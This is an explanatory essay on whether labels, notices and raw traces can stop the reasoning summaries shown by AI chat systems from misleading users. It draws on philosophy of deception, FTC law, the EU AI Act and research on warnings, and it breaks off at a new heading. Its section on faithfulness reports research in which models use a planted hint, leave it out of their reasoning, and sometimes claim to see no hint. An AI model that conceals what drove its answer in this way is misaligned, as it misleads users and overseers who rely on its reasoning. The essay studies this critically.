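# Disclosure designs for simplified accounts of AI reasoning: can labels, limits, indicators and raw traces stop them from deceiving?

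## What does an AI system show when it displays its reasoning?

Many AI systems show an account of their reasoning along with their answers. In a chat application, this account usually appears in a foldable panel above the reply, under a heading such as "Thinking", and describes in a few sentences or paragraphs how the system approached the question. These systems use reasoning models, which are language models that write intermediate text before answering and draw on it when they answer. Users usually see a shorter version of this text, often written by a second model. Researchers have also found that the intermediate text itself can omit what made the model answer as it did. Users may therefore misunderstand where an answer came from. One type of remedy is disclosure, such as a label on the panel, a notice about its limits, an indicator of each account's reliability, or access to the original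 text. Whether any of these could work depends partly on how the system produces the text in the panel.

### From question to panel

A model that answers in a single pass has no chance to check its work or change course. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to its Claude models, lists what a model does when it can reason before answering: it restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. The reasoning text exactly as the model wrote it is called the raw trace, or raw chain of thought. OpenAI says its own models' traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). It bills customers for all of these tokens but does not show them.

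In an example from OpenAI's guide for developers, a developer sends the question "What is the capital of France?" and asks for low reasoning effort and a summary. The reasoning model writes a raw trace, which OpenAI does not return in readable form. A summarizer condenses the trace. The developer's software then receives the summary and the answer as separate items, and the interface puts them on the screen. The reasoning display is whatever the interface presents as the system's reasoning, whether a summary or a raw trace.

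The answer in the example is "The capital of France is Paris." The summary is headed "Answering a simple question" and is 74 words long, while the answer is six. Its narrator calls the question straightforward and the fact well known, mentions the history, art and culture of Paris, thinks it might be nice to add "just a hint of that charm", and finally decides to answer directly and without fluff.

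This summary is a fixed illustration and shouldn't be taken as the output of any current model. The June 2026 edition of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* has the same summary, word for word, under a request to GPT-5.5. By November, OpenAI had changed the model in the request to GPT-6.2 Astra but left the summary unchanged. It is still OpenAI's own example of what developers should expect.

The summary begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question", in the first person and present tense, as if the model that answers were talking while it works. But a separate model writes the summary. In its system card for o1 (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI said in December 2024 that ChatGPT shows users summaries from a "summarizer model", reused from o1's preview versions. For the later models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI tested the summarizer separately for safety, and it scored 0.95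 on a measure of avoiding disallowed content. The "I" in the summary therefore refers to a different model from the one that wrote it. A person summarizing a colleague's notes would normally write "she first considered", so the reader would know that two people were involved.

### What the providers return

Developers send requests to these models from their own software through an API, whose settings determine what an interface can display. Three of the largest providers, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, withhold the raw trace, while the Chinese company DeepSeek returns it, according to its *Thinking Mode*. Google's terms are taken from its *Gemini thinking* as of September 2026, and those of Anthropic and OpenAI date from November.

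| Provider | Who writes the text on display | Can a developer get the raw trace? | What comes back by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A different model from the one that answers | No setting returns it | Nothing readable on newer models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier |
| OpenAI | A summarizer | No | The answer without a summary |
| Google | Google names no separate writer | No, only summaries | The final output alone |
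| DeepSeek | The model that answers | Yes, in a field beside the answer | The raw trace, since thinking is on unless the developer turns it off |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all send developers a model's reasoning in encrypted form. The developer stores the encrypted block and returns it unread, so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning in the next turn of a conversation. Asking the model to include its internal reasoning in the answer may not work either, as Anthropic warns that the system might refuse such requests on several current Claude models.

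The defaults in the table apply to developers, and an ordinary user may never notice them. Whoever builds an interface decides whether to request summaries and what to call them. In the Claude app, for instance, Anthropic shows a timer while the model works, then a "Thinking" section that users can click to see a summary. One of Google's sample programs prints "Thought summary:" above the text. Another, for output that arrives piece by piece, prints "Thinking..." and tags the pieces "[Thought]". A developer who copies the second program will display a summary with no sign that it is one.

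The panel may include progress updates as well as reasoning. Some Claude models write these short notes while they work with tools such as a file editor, to tell the person watching what they have just found and will do next. When a developer asks Anthropic for summarized thinking, the updates come back looking exactly like condensed reasoning. The prompt used to summarize the reasoning can also change. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, and in AWS's *Extended thinking* it tells customers that the summarizer model's prompt "is subject to change". The same trace could therefore produce a different summary a month later, with nothing on the screen to indicate the change.

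When Anthropic first gave Claude an extended thinking mode, it made the thought process visible "in raw form". One reason it gave was that watching the model think makes its answers easier to understand and check. A comment in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which says that a smaller model summarized only the longest traces, around 5% of them, and that users saw the rest in full. Anthropic now shows no raw traces, and says it summarizes them to prevent misuse. Google made a similar change with Gemini 2.5 Pro. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers who had been using the traces to debug their software called the change a "massive regression".

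Raw traces remain available elsewhere, most simply from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A person who runs DeepSeek-R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3 on their own server gets the trace as plain text before the answer, between a pair of markers. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, part of the documentation for a program that serves such models, explains how to separate the trace from the answer. Raw traces can look much like summaries. In DeepSeek's sample conversation about the weather in Hangzhou, the model writes that it must "get tomorrow's date first, then call the weather function". Google's sample summary opens with "I'm considering", and one of Anthropic's opens with "Let me break this down." Both kinds of text are first-person monologues in the present tense, so a reader cannot tell them apart by style.

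### Two gaps between the panel and the answer

A reasoning display can go wrong in two places. The first is the summary, which may misreport the raw trace. Summary fidelity is how well a displayed summary matches that trace. In the Paris example, fidelity depends on whether the trace contained the thought about adding some charm. OpenAI could check the trace for that thought, but a reader of the guide cannot.

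The trace may misrepresent what produced the answer. In interpretability research, the study of how models work inside, an explanation is usually called faithful if it accurately reflects the causal factors that produced the output (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). Experiments suggest that a trace can be unfaithful even though the model wrote it on the way to the answer. Researchers add a hint towards one answer to the prompt, check whether the model's answer follows the hint, and then search the trace for any mention of it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and reports that models frequently use the hint and leave it out of the trace. Some models even write that they see no hint, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*.

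A trace can also be idle. Models sometimes keep writing long after they have locked in their answer, a pattern for which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses the word "performative". The same review includes a finding on the other side, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Much may therefore depend on the question. One of Anthropic's sample requests asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary goes through three divisions:

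$$1071 = 2 \cdot 462 + 147, \qquad 462 = 3 \cdot 147 + 21, \qquad 147 = 7 \cdot 21 + 0.$$

Each line depends on the remainder from the line before, so it is plausible that the written steps helped the model reach 21. The sample summary for Paris, however, states the answer in its first sentence without deriving it from anything. Even a perfect record of that trace would not explain how the model arrived at "Paris".

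The two gaps are independent, and a small addition to the example makes this visible. Developers often give a model standing instructions that users never see. Suppose the developer here has told the model to reply in one sentence, and that this instruction is the reason the answer is so short. The user opens the panel and reads that the fact is well known and that the narrator wants to keep things brief. There are at least two ways in which that text could have come about:

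- The trace never mentions the instruction. The model wrote that it would be brief because the fact is well known, and the summarizer passed this on correctly. Summary fidelity is high, and the trace is unfaithful.
- The trace does mention the instruction. The summarizer dropped it and kept the remark about a well-known fact. The trace is faithful on this point, and summary fidelity is low.

The user reads the same words in both cases and draws the same false conclusion. A better summarizer would fix the display only where the trace had mentioned the instruction. Training the model to disclose more in its traces would not help where the summarizer cuts the disclosure.

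The gaps must also be checked in different ways. Anyone who has both the summary and the trace can judge fidelity by comparing them, although at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google only the provider has both in readable form. Comparing texts is not enough to judge faithfulness, which requires changing the prompt or the trace and seeing how this affects the answer, as in the experiments with hints.

### Where the idea of a surrogate comes from

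Showing users a simplified stand-in for an AI's process has a respectable source in interface design. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) observes that people now tell a system what result they want and leave the method to the machine. One of the paper's aims for designers is "process alignment", the user's ability to control or influence how the AI produces the result. Direct control can be hard to build because a model may work in a way foreign to people. An image generator, for example, may start from pure statistical noise.

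They suggest letting the AI finish and then reverse-engineering a simplified representation of the process that the user can control. They call this a "surrogate process", adapting the term "surrogate model", which means a simplified version of a complex model. LIME, a technique for explaining the predictions of machine-learning systems, uses surrogate models. An example of a surrogate process is editable pseudocode, a plain-language outline that one system shows in place of the program it has written.

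Terry and colleagues were mainly interested in control, though they also expected a surrogate to help people understand what the system had done. They explicitly exclude deceptive AI from their scope. Their version also has a safeguard. A user who edits the surrogate and runs it again sees a new result, and if the surrogate misdescribes the process, there is a fair chance that the result will be noticeably wrong.

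A reasoning summary is a surrogate account, a simplified account shown in place of the process that actually produced the answer. It gives the user no control over that process because nothing feeds back from it. At Anthropic, the model that does the thinking never receives the summary, and if a developer writes their own text into an empty thinking field and sends it back, the system ignores it. Users therefore cannot test the account by acting on it, and can do little with it except read it as a record of what happened.

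An inaccurate account can deceive readers who use it this way, and the providers recommend this use. Anthropic tells users of the Claude app that reviewing the summary can be valuable for "verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". Google, in the edition of *Gemini thinking* for its older interface, advises developers who get a disappointing answer to study the thought summaries, where they can see how the model "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". A reader who follows that advice with the Paris summary will believe that the model considered a remark about the city's charm and rejected it, but OpenAI does not return the trace that could confirm this.

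## When does a disclosure stop an account from deceiving?

Suppose the raw trace in the Paris example never mentioned the city's charm. The summary would then mislead users about how the model worked, but many philosophers would hesitate to say that OpenAI had deceived them, because they think deception requires intent. On that view, a company can offer a clear notice as evidence of good faith. But if leaving people with a false belief is enough to deceive them, the notice has to remove that belief.

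### Deception with and without intent

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls this too broad. In one example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Steffi has caused a false belief by accident, and many philosophers don't want to count such cases as deception. The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Philosophers who accept this definition use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

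One way to deceive without lying is to palter, which means intentionally implying a falsehood with a true statement. The encyclopedia's example is Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which he meant people to take as a denial that there had ever been one. A reasoning summary could mislead in a similar way if each sentence matches something in the trace but the whole falsely implies that those thoughts produced the answer. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that someone believe the falsehood. A notice that reaches the reader in time can therefore prevent deception, whatever the provider intended.

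Some philosophers define deception more broadly than the traditional definition does. Thomas Carson still requires intent, but deceivers don't have to know that the belief they cause is false. It is enough that they don't believe it is true. In a case from this debate, Michael doesn't know what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe. If the bridge is dangerous, Michael has deceived Gertrude. A provider that tells users its summaries are accurate without ever comparing them with the traces is in much the same position.

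Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan define deception more broadly, to include allowing a false belief as well as causing one, and they don't require intent. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, also accepts that deception can be inadvertent, and counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads the other person to a false conclusion.

A provider's summaries may leave many users with a false belief about how the model reached its answers. Whether the provider has deceived them depends on how deception is defined and on what the provider wanted and knew.

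| Definition of deceiving | Provider wants the misreading | Provider knows of it and changes nothing | Provider doesn't know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionally causing a false belief | Deceives | Disputed | Doesn't deceive |
| Intentionally causing or allowing one | Deceives | Deceives | Doesn't deceive |
| Causing or allowing one, with or without intent | Deceives | Deceives | Deceives |

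The disputed case is probably the most realistic. Anthropic says it summarizes traces to prevent misuse, and a provider with that aim may foresee that users will misread the summaries without wanting them to. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether effects that people foresee but don't aim at are intentional. But the excuse weakens if the provider has seen research on the misreading and then releases the same first-person panel again. Carson also counts intentionally causing someone to *persist* in a false belief as deception, and the provider has at least chosen a design that it knows will sustain the false belief.

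Hiding the raw trace could count as deception for Chisholm and Feehan, who include preventing someone from acquiring a true belief, for example by hiding a section of the newspaper. The encyclopedia reports the objection that someone denied information is ignorant rather than mistaken. That seems right for reasoning displays. When Anthropic returns nothing readable by default on its newer models, users don't learn how the model worked, but they also don't form a false belief about it, as they would if they mistook a summary for the trace.

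The broad sense of deception, which doesn't depend on intent, is more useful for judging remedies because a notice can change what its readers believe but not what a company intended. Outsiders can also measure readers' beliefs, whereas a company's intentions usually come out only in court, if at all. Intent still matters a good deal for blame. Anyone who prefers to reserve "deceive" for intentional cases can read "mislead" instead without changing what the notice has to do.

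### What a reader must know about a simplification

Simplified accounts are often false in ways that do no harm. The London Underground map straightens the lines and evens out the distances between stations, and passengers find their way better for it. Physics students learn the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. The law assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another, and both assumptions are false of every real gas. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods". Elgin argues that they give genuine understanding because they bring out features that the model shares with the real thing. A critic could reply that the true parts of the model do all the teaching and the false parts are merely convenient. Even so, the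 law deceives no physicist.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies this reasoning to AI. Critics object that surrogate accounts of AI systems are only after-the-fact rationalizations. Fleisher replies that scientists' models idealize too, and that an explanation can give adequate understanding without matching the system perfectly or computing its result in a similar way.

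The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using opaque models in high-stakes cases because explanations of them "must be wrong". Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth and that scientists routinely introduce distortions on purpose. Sullivan still wants to separate idealizations from deceptive explanations, so the defense doesn't excuse every false account.

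This is the best case for disclosure. If Fleisher and Sullivan are right, a summary isn't deceptive merely because a second model wrote it or because it leaves out most of the trace. A provider would only have to tell readers what kind of account they are reading.

But readers need to know quite a lot for this to work: what the account simplifies, and in which respects. Users of the gas law know this so precisely that they can write the missing physics back in. The van der Waals equation,

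$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT,$$

adds one term for the attraction between molecules, with strength $a$, and one for the space they take up, $b$. If both are zero, the ideal law returns. A physicist therefore also knows when to distrust the simple version, such as when a gas is under high pressure.

A tourist might take the Underground from Leicester Square to Covent Garden, though the two stations are less than 300 meters apart. The tourist knows that the Underground map is simplified, since nobody thinks the tunnels are straight and brightly colored. But the tourist doesn't know that the map simplifies distance, the one thing that matters for deciding whether to walk.

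The reader of a reasoning summary is more like the tourist than the physicist. In the earlier example, the answer was short because of a hidden instruction from the developer, but the summary gave the reason as the fact being well known. A user could know that the text is a summary and still believe that explanation. To avoid the mistake, the user would have to know that the summary might omit what determined the answer's length.

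The comparison with science makes reasoning displays look better than they are for two further reasons. First, physicists chose the ideal gas law's two false assumptions, and these stay the same every time someone uses it, whereas a summarizer drops different things from different traces without anyone deciding in advance what they will be. A general notice can warn readers that something may be missing, but it can't identify what is missing from a particular account. Second, the tourist can discover the map's error by walking, but users who see only a summary have no similar way to check it.

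### Fair notice and uptake

A provider may describe the limits of its summaries without changing what many users believe. It has met a standard of fair notice if it stated the limits clearly where users could find them, but it meets a standard of uptake only if users end up with a true belief. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued over the same choice of standard for a patient's informed consent to an operation.

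The case for fair notice is that people should answer for what they control. A doctor can choose what to say but can't make a patient understand it. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), an influential US decision on consent, the court held that a doctor fulfills the duty to disclose by making a reasonable effort to convey the information, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor, doesn't fully grasp it. Fair notice also gives companies a rule they can check before release, and it respects users who would rather not read the details. But a company can comply while nearly everyone remains mistaken, even if it knows this from its own research.

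The argument for requiring uptake is that people disclose things to change what others believe. A patient who signs a form without understanding it has not meaningfully agreed to the operation. However, no speaker can guarantee uptake, because some users will skip any notice and others will read it and forget. A strict uptake standard would make providers responsible for the most careless reader, and might push them to interrupt everybody with quizzes.

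In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill object to parts of both positions. They treat informing as something a speaker does with a particular audience, rather than as a doctor handing information over to a patient. Informing fails if the audience can't follow or assess what the speaker says, which counts against a bare notice. But they also reject the demand for fully explicit and specific consent, because no real patient could give it.

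Their position suggests a more modest aim, which is to communicate well enough for the people who receive the information. A provider could do this for many kinds of information, but it is harder for statements about reasoning summaries, because users who can't see the trace can't assess what the provider tells them about it.

A workable standard is to ask what a reasonable user is likely to believe after seeing the display and the notice together. This lies between asking only whether a notice exists and asking whether every user understood it. The test is still the notice's effect, but on typical users, so a notice doesn't fail just because one inattentive reader misunderstood it. US consumer law has used a standard of this kind for decades.

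### How US law treats fine print

The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, enforces the US ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. In a policy statement to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

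The FTC has to show only that people were likely to be misled, not that anyone actually was. The second element protects companies from liability for eccentric readings. The statement quotes an earlier decision that a seller of "Danish pastry" isn't liable just because a few people think all of it comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company targets a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would take the claim.

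The FTC judges the "net impression" of the whole rather than the literal truth of its parts. Accurate text may fail to correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. In a later statement on advertising, the FTC (2016) explained that format also counts. A regulator who applied this test to a reasoning panel would consider the heading "Thinking", the first-person voice, any notice and the provider's help pages together. The third element, materiality, looks easy to meet. The FTC has treated information about a product's purpose and efficacy as material, and providers recommend their summaries to users for checking how the model reached an answer. A user who thinks the check has succeeded is likely to rely on the answer more.

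The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013), staff guidance for online advertisers, explains how to make a disclosure "clear and conspicuous". Advertisers should build the qualification into the claim itself where they can. Otherwise they should put it as close to the claim as possible, repeat it where necessary, and keep it out of the terms of use. If the disclosure is behind a link, they should label the link to show why the disclosure matters and monitor how many people click it. The FTC's "ultimate test", which is very close to uptake, is whether the information is "actually conveyed to consumers", so following these steps isn't a defense in itself.

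Under the guidance, a disclosure can qualify a claim but "cannot cure a false claim". If the disclosure contradicts the claim, the advertiser has to change the claim. In a post for businesses, FTC staff suggest that trouble writing an effective disclosure is a hint that the claim may be deceptive.

Truthful fine print can fall far short of preventing deception. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered about 4.4 million mailings from a group of internet companies. Most contained a $3.50 rebate check attached to something that looked like an invoice. According to small print on the back, anyone who cashed the check agreed to pay for internet access every month. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed or deposited the checks, and the companies added $19.95 or $29.95 a month to their phone bills. Fewer than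 1% of those customers ever logged on.

The companies pointed out that the small print was true and cited a study to show that it was clear. Of 256 participants who read the text, 87.9% understood what cashing the check meant. The court was not persuaded, because the study showed only that people could understand the notice once someone pointed it out to them. It hadn't tested whether they would notice it themselves. The court found the mailing deceptive because of the net impression it created.

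The judges' treatment of intent also fits the philosophical split quite well. A company can break the law without meaning to deceive anyone. To hold an owner personally liable, the FTC had to show more, such as knowledge of the deception or reckless indifference to the truth. The court held one owner liable partly because his billing manager had told him that many customers didn't know they were customers.

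In January 2026 another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, decided a case in which the fine print directly contradicted the advertisement. The FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reproduces the opinion. Corpay, which sells fuel cards to businesses, advertised savings of 5 cents a gallon and named Chevron, Texaco and four other brands that accepted the card. The fine print excluded those six brands from the discount. Corpay's employees had enlarged copies of the disclosures so that they could read them. The court ruled against the company, citing an earlier decision that required a disclaimer to be prominent and unambiguous enough "to change the apparent meaning of the claims".

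These rules could soon apply more directly to AI. On July 1, 2026, the FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, about companies that steer a model's output against what consumers reasonably expect. It says that such a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by being truthful about its model's aims. *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that the disclosure must be more prominent the further the model departs from ordinary expectations. The proposal is mainly aimed at state laws such as Colorado's and creates no new obligations by itself. Still, the principle would be demanding for reasoning displays, because few people would expect the "I" in a panel to refer to one model while another writes the text.

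The FTC's rules are more settled than the way it enforces them. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) threw out an FTC order against advertisements for "free" TurboTax software because an in-house judge had decided the claim. The ruling was about who may decide such cases. The FTC brought its cases against Cyberspace.com and Corpay in ordinary federal courts.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, deals specifically with AI transparency but hardly addresses whether a reasoning display is accurate. *You Talkin to Me*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes four separate obligations, which cover AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorization, and deepfakes. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, says the article's primary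 aim is to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI or AI-made content.

Two of these duties could apply to a chatbot with a reasoning panel. The provider must make sure people know that they are talking to an AI, and it must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. A reasoning summary is AI-generated text, so the marking duty may well cover it. For systems already on the market before August, the European Commission (2026) gave December 2 as the start date for that duty. But both duties concern where the text came from, so a provider could meet both and still show users summaries that misreport the traces.

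The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 in July 2026 and has published them on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). They are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the article, but they are not binding, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *EU AI Act Update*. They could not add a duty of accuracy that the article lacks. Europe's nearest equivalent to the FTC's test is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, under which a practice can be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even when the information in it is correct.

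### A test in four parts

Philosophy and consumer law point to the same conditions for a successful notice. A disclosure stops a reasoning display from deceiving if:

1. users see the notice;
2. they understand it;
3. it corrects the specific false belief that the display would otherwise give them;
4. the display doesn't contradict it.

The first three conditions form a chain, and a notice loses some users at each link. The share of users it corrects is

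$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{understood} \mid \text{seen}) \times P(\text{corrected} \mid \text{understood}).$$

In an invented example, 60% of users see a notice, 80% of those understand it, and half of those give up the false belief, so the notice corrects 24% of users. A high rate at one step is therefore little evidence that the notice works. The 87.9% figure from the Cyberspace.com study covers only understanding, and research on warnings suggests that seeing the notice is often the weakest step. A provider could measure all three steps before it releases a display.

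Whether a disclosure meets the third condition depends on which belief is false. A reasoning summary can give a user at least three false beliefs: that the model that answered also wrote the summary, that the summary leaves out nothing important, and that the reasoning it describes produced the answer. "Another model wrote this summary" would correct the first belief and weaken the second, but would not correct the third. A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" may be true and clear, but it corrects none of these beliefs because it is about the answer.

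Checking the fourth condition requires no user testing, only reading everything the provider shows and tells people about the panel. Suppose a notice reading "This text may not reflect how the model reached its answer" sits above a first-person account of the model reaching its answer, and the help page recommends that account for verifying the model's conclusions. More people would see a larger notice, but the provider would still be telling them two incompatible things.

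## Do people notice, understand and act on warnings?

Researchers have studied warnings for about sixty years, on medicines, cigarettes, alcohol and, more recently, web browsers. In their experiments, some warnings stopped everyone, while others worked no better than no warning. Hardly any of this work concerns AI, but it does measure the steps between seeing a notice and acting on it.

### From the notice to the decision

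Many of these researchers use psychologist Michael Wogalter's communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. In this model, a source, such as a manufacturer, sends a warning through a channel, such as a label, to a receiver. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) used the model to organize research on workplace warnings and listed the stages the receiver then goes through. An AI provider might, for example, put the line "This summary may leave out what determined the answer" under its reasoning panel.

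- Attention: the user has to look away from the answer to the notice, and keep looking long enough to read it.
- Comprehension: the user has to work out what the line means, including that the missing part could be the very thing that decided the answer.
- Beliefs and attitudes: the user has to accept that the line is true and applies to the summary on the screen. Someone who has always found the summaries sensible may take it for legal boilerplate.
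- Motivation: the user has to care enough to go to some trouble.
- Behavior: the user has to do something differently, such as checking the answer elsewhere before relying on it.

These stages fill in the chain from seeing a notice to giving up a false belief, and users again drop out at each one. In an invented example, 40% of users notice the line, half of those read it, 60% of the readers understand it, and half of those who understand it apply it:

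$$0.40 \times 0.50 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.06.$$

Out of 1,000 users, the notice helps 60. If the provider made it so prominent that everybody saw it, it would help 150. If the provider instead rewrote it so that every reader understood it, it would help 100. Even with both changes, it would help only 250.

A warning can also fail to reach users. Wogalter and colleagues (2002) reproduce a diagram in which safety information passes from the manufacturer through distributors and employers to the end user. Similarly, when a developer builds an app on a provider's model, reasoning summaries reach users through the developer, who may leave out a notice that the provider recommends.

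### What sixty online shoppers did

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, counted how many people got through each stage. They told sixty people in Pittsburgh that the study was about online shopping. The participants bought paper clips on Amazon and a cheap item on eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase they checked their email. The researchers, posing as the store, had sent a message threatening to cancel an order unless the participant followed a link to a fake login page.

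Forty participants had browsers that interrupted them at this point and made them choose whether to continue. Ten saw a version of Internet Explorer's warning that the researchers call passive, a small box that users could only dismiss. Another ten got no warning.

| Warning | People | Saw it | Read all of it | Understood its meaning | Entered login details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 20 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
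| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 19 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 10 | – | – | – | 9 |

Six of the ten users missed the passive warning at least once. It could take five seconds to appear, and if a user had already started typing, the next keystroke closed it. Only one of the eight who saw it heeded it.

Internet Explorer's interrupting warning did much better than that but worse than Firefox's. The groups were small, and people used the browser they already had, so differences between the users could explain some of the gap. But half of the people who got the Internet Explorer warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth for Firefox. Microsoft used a similar screen for a less serious problem, and some participants had learned to dismiss it, including one who said, "Oh, I always ignore those."

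The Firefox results don't fully fit the stage model. Of the 20 Firefox users, seven didn't read the whole warning and three misunderstood it, yet all 20 left the fake site. Two Internet Explorer users thought the site was broken and closed the window four or five times without reading anything, which protected them just as well. A browser maker can design a warning so that a confused user is likely to do the safe thing.

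Of the people who obeyed the warnings and left the fake sites, 32% thought Amazon and eBay would now cancel their orders, because they still believed the emails were genuine. This hardly matters for a browser maker, since nobody in that group lost a password. But a notice on a reasoning display has to correct a belief, so it only partly succeeds if a user acts cautiously for the wrong reason.

### Why people skip long disclosures

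Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* reports that 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join". Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that would take an adult about 30 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would take 16 minutes. The law professor Jeff Sovern quotes a clause in those terms under which users immediately assigned their first-born child to the network. According to Fortune (2016), 98% of participants missed the "gotcha" clauses.

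Students joining a social network have little reason to spend half an hour reading a contract, but a ten-word notice would take only a few seconds, so the experiment can't predict how many people would read one under a panel. It is directly relevant to help pages and system cards, where providers currently make most of their disclosures about their summaries.

A link to such a page doesn't solve the problem. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied 25.4 million browser warnings using data that users had agreed to share with Google and Mozilla. Some of these warnings concerned a site's security certificate, the file that a browser uses to check that the site is genuine. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of those warnings. No Firefox users in the data opened a similar link to technical details.

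In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure laws require too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to present them well, and consumers have to find them, understand them and use them in a decision that they may not want to spend time on. Shorter and plainer notices don't solve the problem, in the professors' view, because each notice competes with all the others for attention. A patient might manage one page about a drug, but also gets pages from banks, landlords, employers and websites. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that lawmakers should largely give up on mandated disclosure.

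A common objection is that a disclosure can help people who never read it, because a few journalists or consumer groups who do can embarrass a company into improving its product. This is a fair point about contracts and prices, and it could apply to reasoning displays too, but it helps users only after the company changes something. Until then, those who don't read the notice go on believing what the panel suggests. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's conclusion also seems too sweeping, given how well some browser warnings have worked.

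### How repetition wears a warning out

People pay less attention to something they have seen repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that.

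Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days to test whether attention recovers overnight, which scans within a single session can't show. People's eyes rested on about 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to make up for the losses.

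The same researchers then ran a field experiment, which is more useful here because it measured what people did. They built an app store and had 102 students download and rate three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were dangerous, such as recording through the microphone at any time, and the students had to pass a quiz on them before starting. They also knew they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

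At first, students refused 87% of the dangerous apps. Three weeks later they refused 64%. By then, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing colors, symbols or animations refused 76%.

Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these decisions. Leaving aside the recovery after a day's rest, it gives the probability $p$ that a student with the unchanging design refuses a dangerous app after seeing $n$ warnings:

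$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2.082 - 0.027\,n.$$

With $n = 0$, $p$ is about 0.89. After 71 warnings, the average number each student saw, $p$ falls to 0.54. A single warning barely changes $p$, but the effect accumulates. With one notice per answer, someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would see 71 notices in under four days, although the rate of decline may not be exactly the same for a different kind of notice.

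Some of the decline may be due to weaker motivation rather than weaker attention. A student who refused an app had to find another one, and this probably became more tedious each week. But both groups had to do this, and the decline was smaller in the group whose warnings changed, so how the warning looked must account for a good part of the difference.

Varying the design is therefore worth doing. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* reports that researchers who conducted a meta-analysis of these warnings also recommend rotating several messages. Even so, the students with changing warnings slipped by 11 points in three weeks. Habituation can also keep people from noticing that the message itself has changed. In an online experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only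 14% noticed at once when its text changed. If a provider used its standing notice to announce a serious new problem, few people might read it.

### Warnings that people heed

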